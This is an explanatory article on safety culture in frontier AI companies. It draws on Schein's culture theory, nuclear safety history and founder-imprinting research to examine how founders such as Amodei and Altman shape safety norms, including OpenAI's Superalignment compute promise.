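# Founders and safety culture in AI companies

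## What safety culture is, and who leads the AI companies

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight people in an organisation give to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as speed or revenue. The term comes from nuclear power. It matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because a handful of companies build the most capable models and also do most of the work of finding and containing those models' dangers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their founders still run or control most of them. A founder chooses the first employees and goals, and often keeps the power to overrule everyone else long after the company has grown.

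The dangers vary a lot. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of misuse, economic disruption and the loss of control over increasingly powerful systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Other harms are more immediate. BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026) reported that authorities in several jurisdictions were investigating xAI because its Grok chatbot could generate sexualized images of children and intimate images of people without their consent. It is hard to know how the companies weigh such dangers internally, because most of the public evidence comes from the companies, journalists' unnamed sources or people who left.

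### Three levels of culture

Safety specialists most often start from the account of culture given by Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the MIT Sloan School of Management. *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014) defines culture as what a group has learned over its history while solving the problems of surviving in the outside world and holding together internally. Its core is the tacit assumptions that members share, take for granted and act on every day.

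Schein's textbook chapter *The Structure of Culture* sorts the parts of a culture by how visible they are. Artifacts, the things a visitor can see or hear, are the most visible. His article *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* lists office layout, dress, patterns of behaviour, charters and the material that new employees receive, and he warns that such data are "easy to obtain but hard to interpret". Espoused values are less visible, and are the principles that members state when asked to explain what they do. Basic assumptions are the least visible, and members rarely state them because they no longer notice them.

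The levels of a company's culture can conflict. Schein described an American company whose managers praised teamwork and used group exercises to reach consensus, so their practice matched their stated value. But the decisions did not last. After each meeting, the effective managers privately made deals with every colleague they depended on. To find the underlying assumption, Schein asked groups of employees why their decisions failed. He found that people at companies of this sort assumed only an individual can really be accountable for a result. Pay and rewards were based on that assumption rather than on teamwork.

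A hypothetical AI company can show the same pattern with higher stakes. It publishes a policy on dangerous capabilities and employs a team of testers, and its chief executive says at every staff meeting that safety comes first. But everyone knows, though nobody has said it, that launch dates do not move. So a tester who finds something odd the evening before a launch will look for a reason to call it harmless. An inspector with a checklist would approve the company's practices and stated values but miss the unspoken assumption that affects the tester's decision.

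nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes a passage in which Schein advises looking for places where behaviour and stated values conflict, then working out what is driving the behaviour. But when he quoted an executive who wanted "the world's best and cost effective safety program", he inferred from the phrase that cost was the man's real concern. He may have been right, but every safety programme has a budget, and one phrase can't show whether the executive would put cost ahead of safety.

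Public statements by AI founders call for similar caution. On the day of the listing Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models, and said that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure". This is a stated value, and so weak evidence of what employees take for granted. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published a few weeks earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed the company's registration document for investors and concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That document is weak evidence too, because lawyers draft such documents to limit liability. A decision in which the company gave something up for safety would be better evidence than either.

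### The term after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" that year in INSAG-1, its summary of the meeting that reviewed the accident. The panel used the phrase again in INSAG-3, a 1988 report on basic safety principles, but still left its meaning open.

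The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991) defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" and do so "as an overriding priority". The definition deliberately covers attitudes as well as structures. According to the report, management should provide a framework of policy, clear responsibilities, money and training, and individuals should respond with a questioning attitude, careful work and open communication. Good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

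INSAG also expected a complacent reception. It predicted that everyone in the industry would read the description and reply, "But this is what we do already." So it went on to list signs that an outsider could check:

- whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available
- whether the plant rewards people for output alone
- whether punishments are so harsh that people hide their errors
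- what managers tell staff when a safety problem delays the restart of a reactor

The panel believed that safety culture "flows down from actions by the senior management", and that anyone judging an organisation should therefore look first at its senior managers. Putting this into practice took longer, and the IAEA (1998) acknowledged that the definition was widely known but its practical applications still lacked an adequate summary.

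The definition is ambiguous. INSAG described a good state of affairs, so by its wording a reckless plant has no safety culture. In Schein's descriptive sense of "culture", every group has assumptions about danger, and they may be bad ones. RSSB, the British rail safety body, notes in *What is safety culture?* that no universal definition exists, and lists alternatives ranging from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here". The descriptive sense is more useful for comparing companies because it allows for weak safety cultures as well as strong ones.

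Schein also doubted that a whole organisation has a single set of assumptions about safety. Executives worry about finances, engineers want to design human error out of the system, and operators have to cope with the surprises. An AI company likewise has researchers, product managers, safety testers and executives, so a former employee who describes "the culture" may have seen only one of these groups at work.

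### Climate, norms and written rules

People often use three related terms as if they meant safety culture. The first is safety climate, which is what employees say in surveys about the priority their organisation currently gives to safety. Schein classed climate as an artifact, the surface level of culture, and complained that many questionnaires presented as measures of culture mostly record how employees feel about their organisation. A good survey result is worth having, but it can change within weeks of an accident or a round of dismissals, while the underlying assumptions change slowly.

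A safety norm is an expectation about safe conduct that colleagues enforce on one another, whether or not anyone has written it down. Schein suggested that a quick way to find a group's norms is to watch how it teaches newcomers and which behaviour it punishes immediately. A written rule exists as soon as someone with authority issues it, and it often differs from the norm. IET's *Safety culture* describes workplaces where people at various levels know that colleagues are ignoring a procedure but let it continue, because ignoring it is "custom and practice" or because they expect a complaint to be unwelcome and to change nothing.

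Schein reported a method that a consultant he worked with uses to bring such gaps into the open. The consultant asks a group of workers which rules matter in their job, and then whether it is ever acceptable to break one of them. The workers always give examples, and he picks one and asks why breaking the rule is acceptable in that case. In New York, workers in manholes had stopped wearing safety glasses on a hot day because the lenses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing. They broke the rule to do the job, and a stricter rule would not have kept the lenses clear. In the power company that Schein observed, the wish to do a job quickly and elegantly often outweighed the safety rules, apart from any pressure from management.

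The most prominent written rules in AI are the companies' safety frameworks, published policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. A framework can require testing before release, but the company's culture shapes how hard testers try to make the model misbehave, and whether they treat a strange result as a fault in the test or as a warning. Culture also influences whether a training run continues over the weekend while an employee investigates a problem, and whether that employee feels free to wake an executive. Employees make most of these decisions before any outsider has seen the model, with a launch date approaching.

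INSAG assumed that a nuclear plant was governed by legislation, overseen by a regulator with real powers, and run by operators who mostly repeat familiar tasks, and it still judged that procedures were insufficient. For unusual tasks that matter for safety, it wanted both written procedures and more deliberate thought. AI developers face unusual tasks with each new generation of models, so they have more reason to rely on judgement but less experience to base it on. The comparison with nuclear power has limits, though. Schein thought that a training programme that worked in construction might be useless in a nuclear plant, and he insisted that danger comes from the work itself, whatever the culture. An AI company with excellent habits could still build something that its staff do not know how to control.

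Schein traced a group's assumptions to its founders and early leaders, who impose their own values through what he called embedding mechanisms, such as hiring, rewards and reactions to a crisis. If the group survives and thrives, he wrote, its members come to take those values for granted. Commercial success can therefore entrench a founder's habits even if they are unsafe, since a company may grow for years before it has a serious failure.

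### Who founded, runs and controls the companies

A founder can have power over a company as its chief executive, the holder of its deciding votes, or the head of a unit inside a larger company. A chief executive hires, promotes and sets deadlines. Whoever holds the deciding votes controls whether the chief executive stays. The head of a unit may shape its daily habits in detail but still depend on the parent company for money and permission. As of December 2026, the five companies combine these positions differently.

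Sam Altman runs OpenAI but does not control it. He founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and has been chief executive since 2019. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company that runs the business. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the following year, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The other five founders also still work there, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*: Tom Brown is in charge of computing, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, Sam McCandlish is chief architect, Christopher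 Olah leads research into the inner workings of models, and Jack Clark leads the Anthropic Institute.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, has no part in the founders' vote.

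Mark Zuckerberg started Meta as Facebook in 2004 with fellow students at Harvard, and he is its chairman and chief executive. His shares with ten votes each give him a majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote him. Reuters cited Meta as a warning about this kind of control because the company for years resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. In 2025 Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead Meta's AI work.

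Of all the founders, Musk has the most control over his company, xAI. He launched it in 2023 with a group of AI researchers, and in February 2026 he merged it into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite business. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists him as founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Yeni Safak's *Tesla board chair says no merger deal yet with SpaceX* puts his share of the votes above 82%, and Mint's *Tesla-SpaceX merger* puts it at 80%. Either share lets him decide a shareholder vote alone, whereas at Anthropic four of the seven founders must agree before their joint vote counts.

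Google DeepMind's staff work under two sets of founders, DeepMind's and Google's. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the merged laboratory. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the hired chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts in 2019 but kept a majority of Alphabet's votes, so they still control the company. Hassabis has no comparable block of votes. He can set his laboratory's habits, but Pichai and Alphabet's board decide its budget and whether he keeps his job.

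## How founders leave their mark on a company

Founders influence a company through their current votes and job titles, and also through choices they made when it had a dozen employees. The effect of those early choices can outlast the founders' control. Researchers use the term "imprinting" for the lasting effect of conditions and choices at a company's founding on how it later works.

The idea comes from *Social Structure and Organizations*, a 1965 chapter by the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. He noticed that organisations of the same kind tend to appear in the same period and keep that period's structure for decades. Founders have to build with the skills, technology and sources of money that exist when they start. The structure may survive because it still works well, members have an interest in keeping it, or no competitor forces a change. Stinchcombe focused more on eras than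 personalities, so on his account OpenAI and xAI should differ partly because they were founded eight years apart, even though Elon Musk helped to found both. Later researchers gave founders a larger role.

### How a founder's opinions become other people's assumptions

*The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1983) describes how a company's culture forms. A founder has an idea and gathers a small group who think it worth some risk. They raise money, incorporate and hire the people they think they need. When the group runs into problems, the founder, who usually has firm views from earlier jobs and upbringing, proposes solutions. People repeat the solutions that seem to work, and those that keep working become tacit assumptions. Schein uses "embedding" only for the step where the founder gets the group to try a solution, which the founder can't guarantee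 will work.

Schein had observed a dozen or more entrepreneurs, often as their consultant, and he disguised three of them as founders A, B and C. A and C both left a clear mark on their companies. Founder A built a large chain of supermarkets and department stores and dominated it until he died in his seventies. Founder C started a manufacturing company with four other people. They agreed about the product but disagreed about how to run an organisation, and after a few years the group split, leaving C in control.

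Founder B set up a chain of financial service companies with little of his own money, found managers he trusted, and stepped in only when he had to save a business. His companies' cultures varied widely, and to understand one, Schein had to study the manager B had put in charge. So a founder's imprint on a company depends on how far he wants to impose himself.

These cases are good for showing how the process might work, but they are a weak test of it. A company has to survive for a while before its founder can hire a consultant, so the cases leave out founders whose beliefs ruined the business in its first year. Schein also had no comparison group.

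### What leaders do, and why it counts for more than what they write

Schein (1990), in *Organizational Culture*, divided embedding mechanisms into primary and secondary ones. The article lists five primary mechanisms, all things that leaders do themselves. Later editions of his textbook add a sixth, how leaders allocate resources.

One of the main ways founders shape a company is through what they pay attention to, measure and control. Founder A turned up at his stores to check small details, and on holiday he rang the office at the same time every day to ask what was going on. His managers therefore had good reason to know the details too. Employees also learn from what a leader rarely asks about. If the head of an AI company asks about the launch date every week and about safety tests once a year, employees can work out that the launch date matters more.

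People learn quickly from how a leader reacts to a crisis, because everyone is watching and tense. Schein gave the example of a group member who attacks the leader. If the leader retaliates, the others stay silent and the critic apologises, the group has begun to learn that nobody attacks the leader. After a few repetitions, members may follow this rule without noticing. If the leader had thanked the critic, the group would have begun to learn a different rule. Employees learn in the same way from how a founder reacts to the first person who asks to delay a launch for safety reasons.

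Founder C's reactions were especially consistent. According to Schein, he became publicly angry with managers who overran a budget without telling him, whatever the cause. He could forgive a bad result, but never a manager's ignorance of it. That habit might help safety by giving people a reason to report trouble early. It might also backfire, because managers who fear a public scolding have a reason to hide trouble they should already have reported. Schein did not record which happened more often.

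Founders can fake enthusiasm for a project more easily than they can fake a commitment of resources, because money or people that go to one project can't go to another. At A's company, one scarce resource was the chance to run a division. A gave divisions to relatives who often had little general management experience, and everyone else could see what that meant for their own careers. In an AI company, the obvious resource to watch is computing power, which safety researchers and product teams both need.

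Leaders also model behaviour and coach people in it. Even after he had made up his mind, C delayed a decision until the people who had to carry it out were convinced. He did this because earlier decisions had gone wrong and his subordinates had then claimed that he made them alone. His managers learned to win support before they acted, partly because he punished those who moved too early.

The way a founder gives out rewards and status can undo such lessons. A said he wanted trust and open communication. But he ignored bad results if a relative was responsible and punished them if anyone else was, and he gave no shares to lieutenants who had been with him for most of the company's life. Some of his best managers left. Schein reported that this puzzled A, but he still would not change his mind.

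The remaining primary mechanism is choosing whom to hire, promote and expel. C's company hired assertive, individualistic people and kept those who were suited to its constant arguments. Employees could disobey a boss, and even benefit from it, if the result was better.

In 1983, Schein thought that leaders shape a company most powerfully through the example they set, what they pay attention to and how they react to critical events. He based this judgement on experience and did not measure the effects.

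The secondary mechanisms are a company's structure, procedures, buildings, stories and formal statements of philosophy. The later textbook adds rites and rituals. Schein ranked these lower because they mostly reinforce what employees have already learned from watching their leaders, and work only when they agree with it. If a charter conflicts with the founder's conduct, the conduct is usually the better guide to who gets promoted.

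His cases show how large the conflict can be. All three founders were obsessed with product quality, and official messages constantly stressed it, but they had trouble seeing that some of their demands forced managers to compromise on it. C officially supported marketing, but he and his engineers assumed that they already understood customers, so parts of the company could not take in complaints when the market changed. These founders were sincere about what they valued, and an AI founder who sets impossible deadlines may be just as sincere about safety.

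Schein thought stories were especially hard for outsiders to interpret. For example, if employees like to tell how the founder stayed up all night to fix a fault before a launch, the lesson may be to take care or to launch on time.

Schein argued in his textbook that structure and procedures reinforce the culture of a young company but constrain later leaders once the company has matured. A safety procedure might therefore have little effect on the founder who wrote it and much more on a successor.

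Schein doubted that a whole organisation shares one set of assumptions, which is also an objection to his account of founders. At A's company, some employees formed a counter-culture and were more loyal to one another than to the firm. Other subcultures formed among younger managers whose function or location kept them away from A. Schein wrote that once a company has many such groups, they negotiate its overall culture. He also wrote that researchers in the field were still looking for hypotheses rather than testing them, so his mechanisms are best read as suggestions about where to look for a founder's influence.

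### A company that fills with people like its founder

A founder can shape a company through who joins and who stays, even without teaching employees anything. In *The People Make the Place*, a 1987 article, the American organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider called this process the attraction, selection and attrition cycle. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, the organisation picks the applicants who seem to suit it, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider traced the cycle back to the founder, whose goals determine what kind of organisation it is. After enough rounds the employees resemble one another, so some of what looks like the company's effect on its people is due to who stayed.

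Schein observed that in companies still shaped by their founder, newcomers who did not share the founding assumptions tended either to leave because they were uncomfortable or to be pushed out by colleagues who found them disruptive. At C's company, those who fitted in felt increasingly like members of a family.

The cycle can work for safety or against it. A founder who talks about danger will attract people who worry about it, and they may stay worried after the founder has lost interest. But Schneider also warned that a company of similar people can become too narrow to notice that the world has changed, and worried people can share a blind spot as easily as careless ones. Attrition also makes surveys hard to interpret. If the employees most anxious about safety resign, the next survey of safety climate may show an improvement because it no longer includes their answers.

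### Five blueprints in Silicon Valley

The best statistical evidence on imprinting by founders comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton began in the 1990s. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) examined how founders' ideas about employment shaped the way staff were later managed at 100 young technology companies. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used an expanded sample of 173 companies in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, medical technology and similar fields. Each had at least ten employees, nearly all were no more than about ten years old, and the typical company was six years old when the researchers first visited.

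The researchers asked a founder of each company whether he or she had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start, and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. Two of the researchers independently coded the answers on three dimensions: what would keep employees at the company, how the company would choose them, and how it would coordinate and control their work. The dimensions allow 36 combinations, but most of the clear answers fell into five.

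Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, counted the founders' blueprints at 156 of the companies:

| Blueprint | What keeps employees | Basis for hiring | Means of control | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture | 49 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 |
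| Commitment | Emotional bond with the company | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct oversight by the boss | 5 |
| None of the five | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 70 |

The categories are rougher than the table suggests. When an answer was ambiguous, the coders defaulted to the options that make up the engineering blueprint, so that group probably includes some founders who had no clear plan. The largest group fits none of the five blueprints. A blueprint also describes what a founder had in mind, which may differ from what employees experienced.

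Founders also had to recall their intentions years later, and they may have adjusted the memory to fit how the company turned out. Baron and colleagues answered this objection well with an earlier finding that the founder's recalled blueprint predicted how heavily a company was managed and administered at the time of the interview, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. If founders had been describing the present company rather than their original intentions, the current executive's answers should have fitted it at least as well. The finding is also the project's most direct evidence of imprinting, because an idea from the founding predicted the company's later shape better than the ideas of the person now running it.

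Nobody assigns founders to companies at random. Burton (2001), in *The company they keep*, examined why new firms start with different employment models. Industry is clearly part of the answer, since Baron and colleagues found that 42.3% of companies in medical technology or research began with the star blueprint, against 1.6% of those in other industries. *Inertia and Change in the Early Years* (1996) reported that founders' blueprints matched their business strategies well at the start and that the match later weakened. So if star companies do well, the cause may be the blueprint, the industry, the strategy or the kind of founder who picks all three. The researchers controlled for industry, but they could not control for everything about the founder.

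### What happened when companies changed blueprint

If founders really imprint their ideas, changing those ideas should cause trouble. Baron and colleagues tested this with staff turnover at 101 companies between 1991 and 1995. The average company lost about 13% of its staff a year. The researchers counted how many of the three dimensions differed between the founder's blueprint and the current chief executive's, and their simplest regression gives:

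√(annual turnover in %) = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed)

Predicted turnover is about 6.7% a year at a company that kept its blueprint, 10.6% at one that changed one dimension of it, 15.3% at one that changed two, and 20.9% at one that changed all three. The gap between no change and complete change is therefore about 14 percentage points. (The paper reports 3.92 points, which comes from squaring the coefficient alone and omitting the constant.) The coefficient hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the company's size, age, venture capital, stock-market listing, industry and changes of chief executive.

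Employee turnover was also higher at companies with a new chief executive, but most of that association disappeared once the researchers controlled for blueprint changes. This suggests that employees left more because the terms of their working life had changed than because the company had a new leader.

The people who left after these changes seem to have been long-serving employees, perhaps because the company was no longer the one they had joined, rather than newcomers who had been drawn by its old reputation and found something different. The researchers had no records of individual departures, so they looked at how long the remaining employees had been there. For each dimension of the blueprint that changed, the share of staff with six months or less at the company was about five percentage points higher, and the share with five years or more was between four and five points lower, after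 allowing for recent turnover. This pattern also fits Schneider's cycle, since people who chose a company for its founding blueprint have the most to lose when it changes. Among 54 companies with full data, higher turnover also went with slower revenue growth.

Baron and colleagues did not know when each company had changed its blueprint, so some may have changed it because people were already leaving. The researchers argued against this, partly because their interviewees described culture changes as divisive and never as a response to high turnover, but they admitted they couldn't rule it out.

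Hannan and colleagues measured the companies' blueprints first and then followed the companies until June 2001. Of the 154 companies, 28 failed, meaning they disbanded, vanished or sold themselves in distress. Changing the blueprint roughly tripled a surviving company's chance of failing in a given month. Hiring an outsider as chief executive without changing the blueprint had no appreciable effect.

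Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) summed this up by saying that what counted was whether the original blueprint survived the change of leader. That claim is too strong, because the study shows fairly well that changing the blueprint is dangerous but not that replacing the founder is safe. Only 18 companies hired an outsider and kept their blueprint, and the estimate for them is so imprecise that it is also consistent with a tripling of the hazard.

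Changing the blueprint had no clear effect on whether a company went public. Among the 42 companies that did so during the study, those that had changed their blueprint without bringing in an outsider grew about 5% a month more slowly in market value. Hannan and colleagues calculated that after three years, an otherwise identical company with a stable blueprint would be worth 5.8 times as much. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because the sample was small and there was a stock-market bubble in the middle of the period.

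The commitment blueprint builds a company on emotional bonds and cultural fit. None of the 11 companies that began with it failed, but that is too few to conclude that founders should adopt it. About 18% of the whole sample failed, and at that rate 11 companies picked at random would all survive roughly one time in nine.

The sample also over-represents survivors. A company had to reach ten employees and still be operating when the researchers found it, so blueprints that made companies fail in their first year or two are under-counted. A hidden crisis could also have caused both the change of blueprint and the later failure. Hannan and colleagues controlled for revenue, but they had no revenue figures for about a third of the company-months and treated those as zero. They also pointed out that changing the blueprint did not lower a company's value on its first day of trading, although a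 lower value might be expected if investors could already see trouble. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out trouble that investors could not see, or trouble at companies that never listed.

### How much of this is about safety

Very little of this research is directly about safety. Stinchcombe and Schneider wrote about organisations in general, and Schein wrote about founders who sold groceries, financial services and manufactured goods. The Stanford researchers measured turnover, revenue, survival, stock-market listings and market value. They did not ask founders what they thought about danger, and they counted only commercial failures. A company could keep its blueprint, retain its staff and prosper while ignoring a serious hazard.

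Employment is therefore an imperfect analogy for safety. Employees notice at once if the company changes how it pays or supervises them, and they can resign over it. A gradual loss of caution is harder to see, especially for people who don't work on safety, so a founder's safety norms might fade without the resignations that follow a change of blueprint. Size is another difference, since the median company in the turnover study had about 40 employees, few enough for a founder to know them all by name.

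One finding bears on when to introduce formal safety procedures. Baron and colleagues found that 16 companies that moved to bureaucracy, either from the engineering blueprint or from no clear type, had higher turnover than similar companies that stayed as they were. Companies that had been bureaucratic from the start had low turnover, even though Silicon Valley's engineers were thought to hate bureaucracy. Only five of these companies supplied turnover figures, so this is a hint at best. One founder, whom the researchers called Z, wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive. She introduced written performance reviews in the first year, when the company was still too small to need a full-time personnel specialist, and her staff rarely left. Founders may likewise find that employees accept formal safety checks more easily if the checks are there from the start than if they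 are added after people have got used to working without them.

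## What AI founders do to set safety norms

AI founders often talk about safety in public, but they mostly make decisions about computing power, promotions and launch dates in private. Outsiders learn of these decisions when someone leaks a document, resigns or testifies in court. The public record therefore covers founders' statements best, although the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein thought employees learn more from what leaders pay attention to, fund and do.

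### Amodei's talks and memos

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good. The company then had about 2,500 people, and he said it had become hard for him to get directly involved in training models, building products and launching them. Working on the culture gave him some influence over decisions that would never reach him.

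Every two weeks, Dario Amodei speaks to all of Anthropic for an hour. He brings a document of three or four pages, goes through three or four topics and then takes questions. Staff named the talks "Dario Vision Quests", which he resisted because it sounded as if he were going off to smoke peyote. Between talks he posts on the company's Slack, often to answer employees' questions or worries from staff surveys. He said he wants a reputation for telling employees the truth, including about problems.

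Schein would probably have ranked answering a staff survey in front of everyone above giving a talk about the company's mission. The talk is close to a formal statement of philosophy, which he counted as a secondary mechanism. Answering the survey is closer to a primary one, because employees can see which complaints get the founder's attention. The talks also take up very little of the 40% of his time that Amodei estimates he spends on culture. If he works 60 hours a week, that is 48 hours every two weeks, and the talk takes one of them. The rest goes to whatever else he counts as culture.

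It also doesn't measure how much attention he gives to safety. He told Patel that a good culture is one where people like their work, trust one another's motives and don't backstab. He listed the topics of the talks as internal matters, models, products, the industry and geopolitics. Danger presumably comes up under most of these. But a united company isn't necessarily a careful one, and employees who trust one another completely may be slow to suspect that a colleague's safety test was sloppy.

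Other people's accounts confirm the practices but are less flattering about their effect. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post profile based on interviews with over a dozen people who know the company's culture, including current and former employees. The Post reported that Amodei's essays, memos and talks had established beliefs that people inside treat as obvious: that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Anthropic's model, Claude, might be conscious. These sound like basic assumptions in Schein's sense, but none is a norm about safe conduct. The first might weaken caution, since people who think a technology is inevitable have less reason to stop building it.

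An anonymous former employee who left in 2026 told the Post that people at Anthropic believe "it's responsible to acquire more power" because they will use it responsibly. This account comes from one person who chose to leave, so others may see the company differently. If the belief is widespread, though, staff would find it hard to recognise any expansion of the company as a risk.

There is better evidence that Amodei believes what he says about danger. In a 2022 internal memo, made public through court records, he estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person at most intellectual work) would destroy or permanently stunt humanity. He was writing for colleagues, four years before Anthropic's shares were on sale to the public. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in the technology publication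 The Information, reports that he has also predicted a 25 percent chance of a very bad outcome. His private and stated estimates match, which suggests he is sincere, but he could still run an unsafe company.

The same profile describes a private meeting in 2026 with investors and advisers. A director proposed a publicity campaign about the good AI could do in areas such as drug discovery, like those Microsoft and Facebook had run at their height. Amodei refused immediately because he thought AI bore more directly on human survival. During the World Cup that summer, Anthropic instead ran a television advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones.

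This account comes from people at the meeting, by way of a reporter and a translator. If it is right, those present probably learned more from the refusal than they would have from another talk, because they watched Amodei turn down something useful to the company. The refusal also has a commercial explanation, since warnings about the danger of AI imply that the product is powerful and set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

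Some investors complained in the profile that Amodei rarely listens to anyone outside his inner circle, even about serious threats to the company, and one compared him to a religious leader. This could help or hurt safety, because a founder who ignores investors is harder to push into an early launch but may also ignore an outsider who has noticed a mistake.

Candour also has drawbacks. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) described how in March 2026, during a dispute with the US military over the use of Claude, the press obtained a memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and called President Trump a petty dictator. The White House was furious, according to Albergotti's sources. Amodei apologised the next day and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Employees who had been told that his internal writing was honest and direct now saw him disown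 some of it, perhaps only to placate the government. He also now has good reason to write more guarded memos. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the workforce at 3,500 by October, about a thousand more than in February, and any of these employees could leak a memo.

It is also unclear whether the talks are what holds Anthropic together. In a Financial Times interview that appeared in Spanish as Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*, Amodei credited his sister Daniela with helping to create the team's trust and loyalty. The 17 longest-serving employees all still worked there at the time, but the company's rapid growth also gave them a financial reason to stay.

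Amodei told Patel he worries that one of the most important decisions will reach him as a half-page memo, with two minutes to choose between A and B, and that he will pick B because he needs to eat lunch. No amount of talking removes this risk. The memo's writer would have more influence than Amodei in that situation, because the writer chose which risks to mention.

### Choosing who joins

Anthropic also screens recruits for cultural fit. According to former employees and an archived careers page that the Post cited, recruits had to pass a "culture interview", even for back-office and policy jobs. One hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that it was a bit like being asked whether you were ready for the cult, though this may have been a joke to soften the rejection.

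The hiring interview makes the effect of Amodei's talks harder to judge. If Anthropic mostly hires people who already worry about AI, Amodei may only be telling them what they believed when they applied. As Schneider argues, a company can come to resemble its founder without the founder persuading anyone. Amodei linked the talks to hiring when he told Patel that he can be unfiltered because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts.

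Some of these habits predate Anthropic. 凤凰网 reports that at OpenAI, Amodei pushed for reviews of "information hazards", meaning research that might be dangerous to share, while the company still encouraged staff to publish. He made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed colleagues printouts. Schein thought founders bring firm views from earlier jobs, and Anthropic's frankness among insiders and secrecy towards everyone else fit that view well.

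### The promise of computing power

A promise of computing power can use far more of a company's resources than one of Amodei's talks, which takes up at most a few thousand hours of staff time. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder and then its chief scientist, would lead it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the team's work. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

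Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* and reported that the team's share of OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets never came close to the promised 20%. Researchers could also request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely turned down this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. One source said the shortage had stopped the team's more ambitious projects.

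The promise was vague enough that people could disagree about whether OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured an amount C of computing capacity by July 2023. The promise could mean:

- 20% of C in each of four years, or 0.8C in total
- 5% of C a year for four years, or 0.2C in total
- 1% or 2% of C a year for three years, and the remaining 14% to 17% in the fourth

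Under the most generous reading, OpenAI promised four times as much computing power as under the others. The baseline in every reading is the capacity OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the company's total if OpenAI kept buying chips. It was also unclear who would receive the computing power. In the announcement, OpenAI called the new team its main research bet, but it dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

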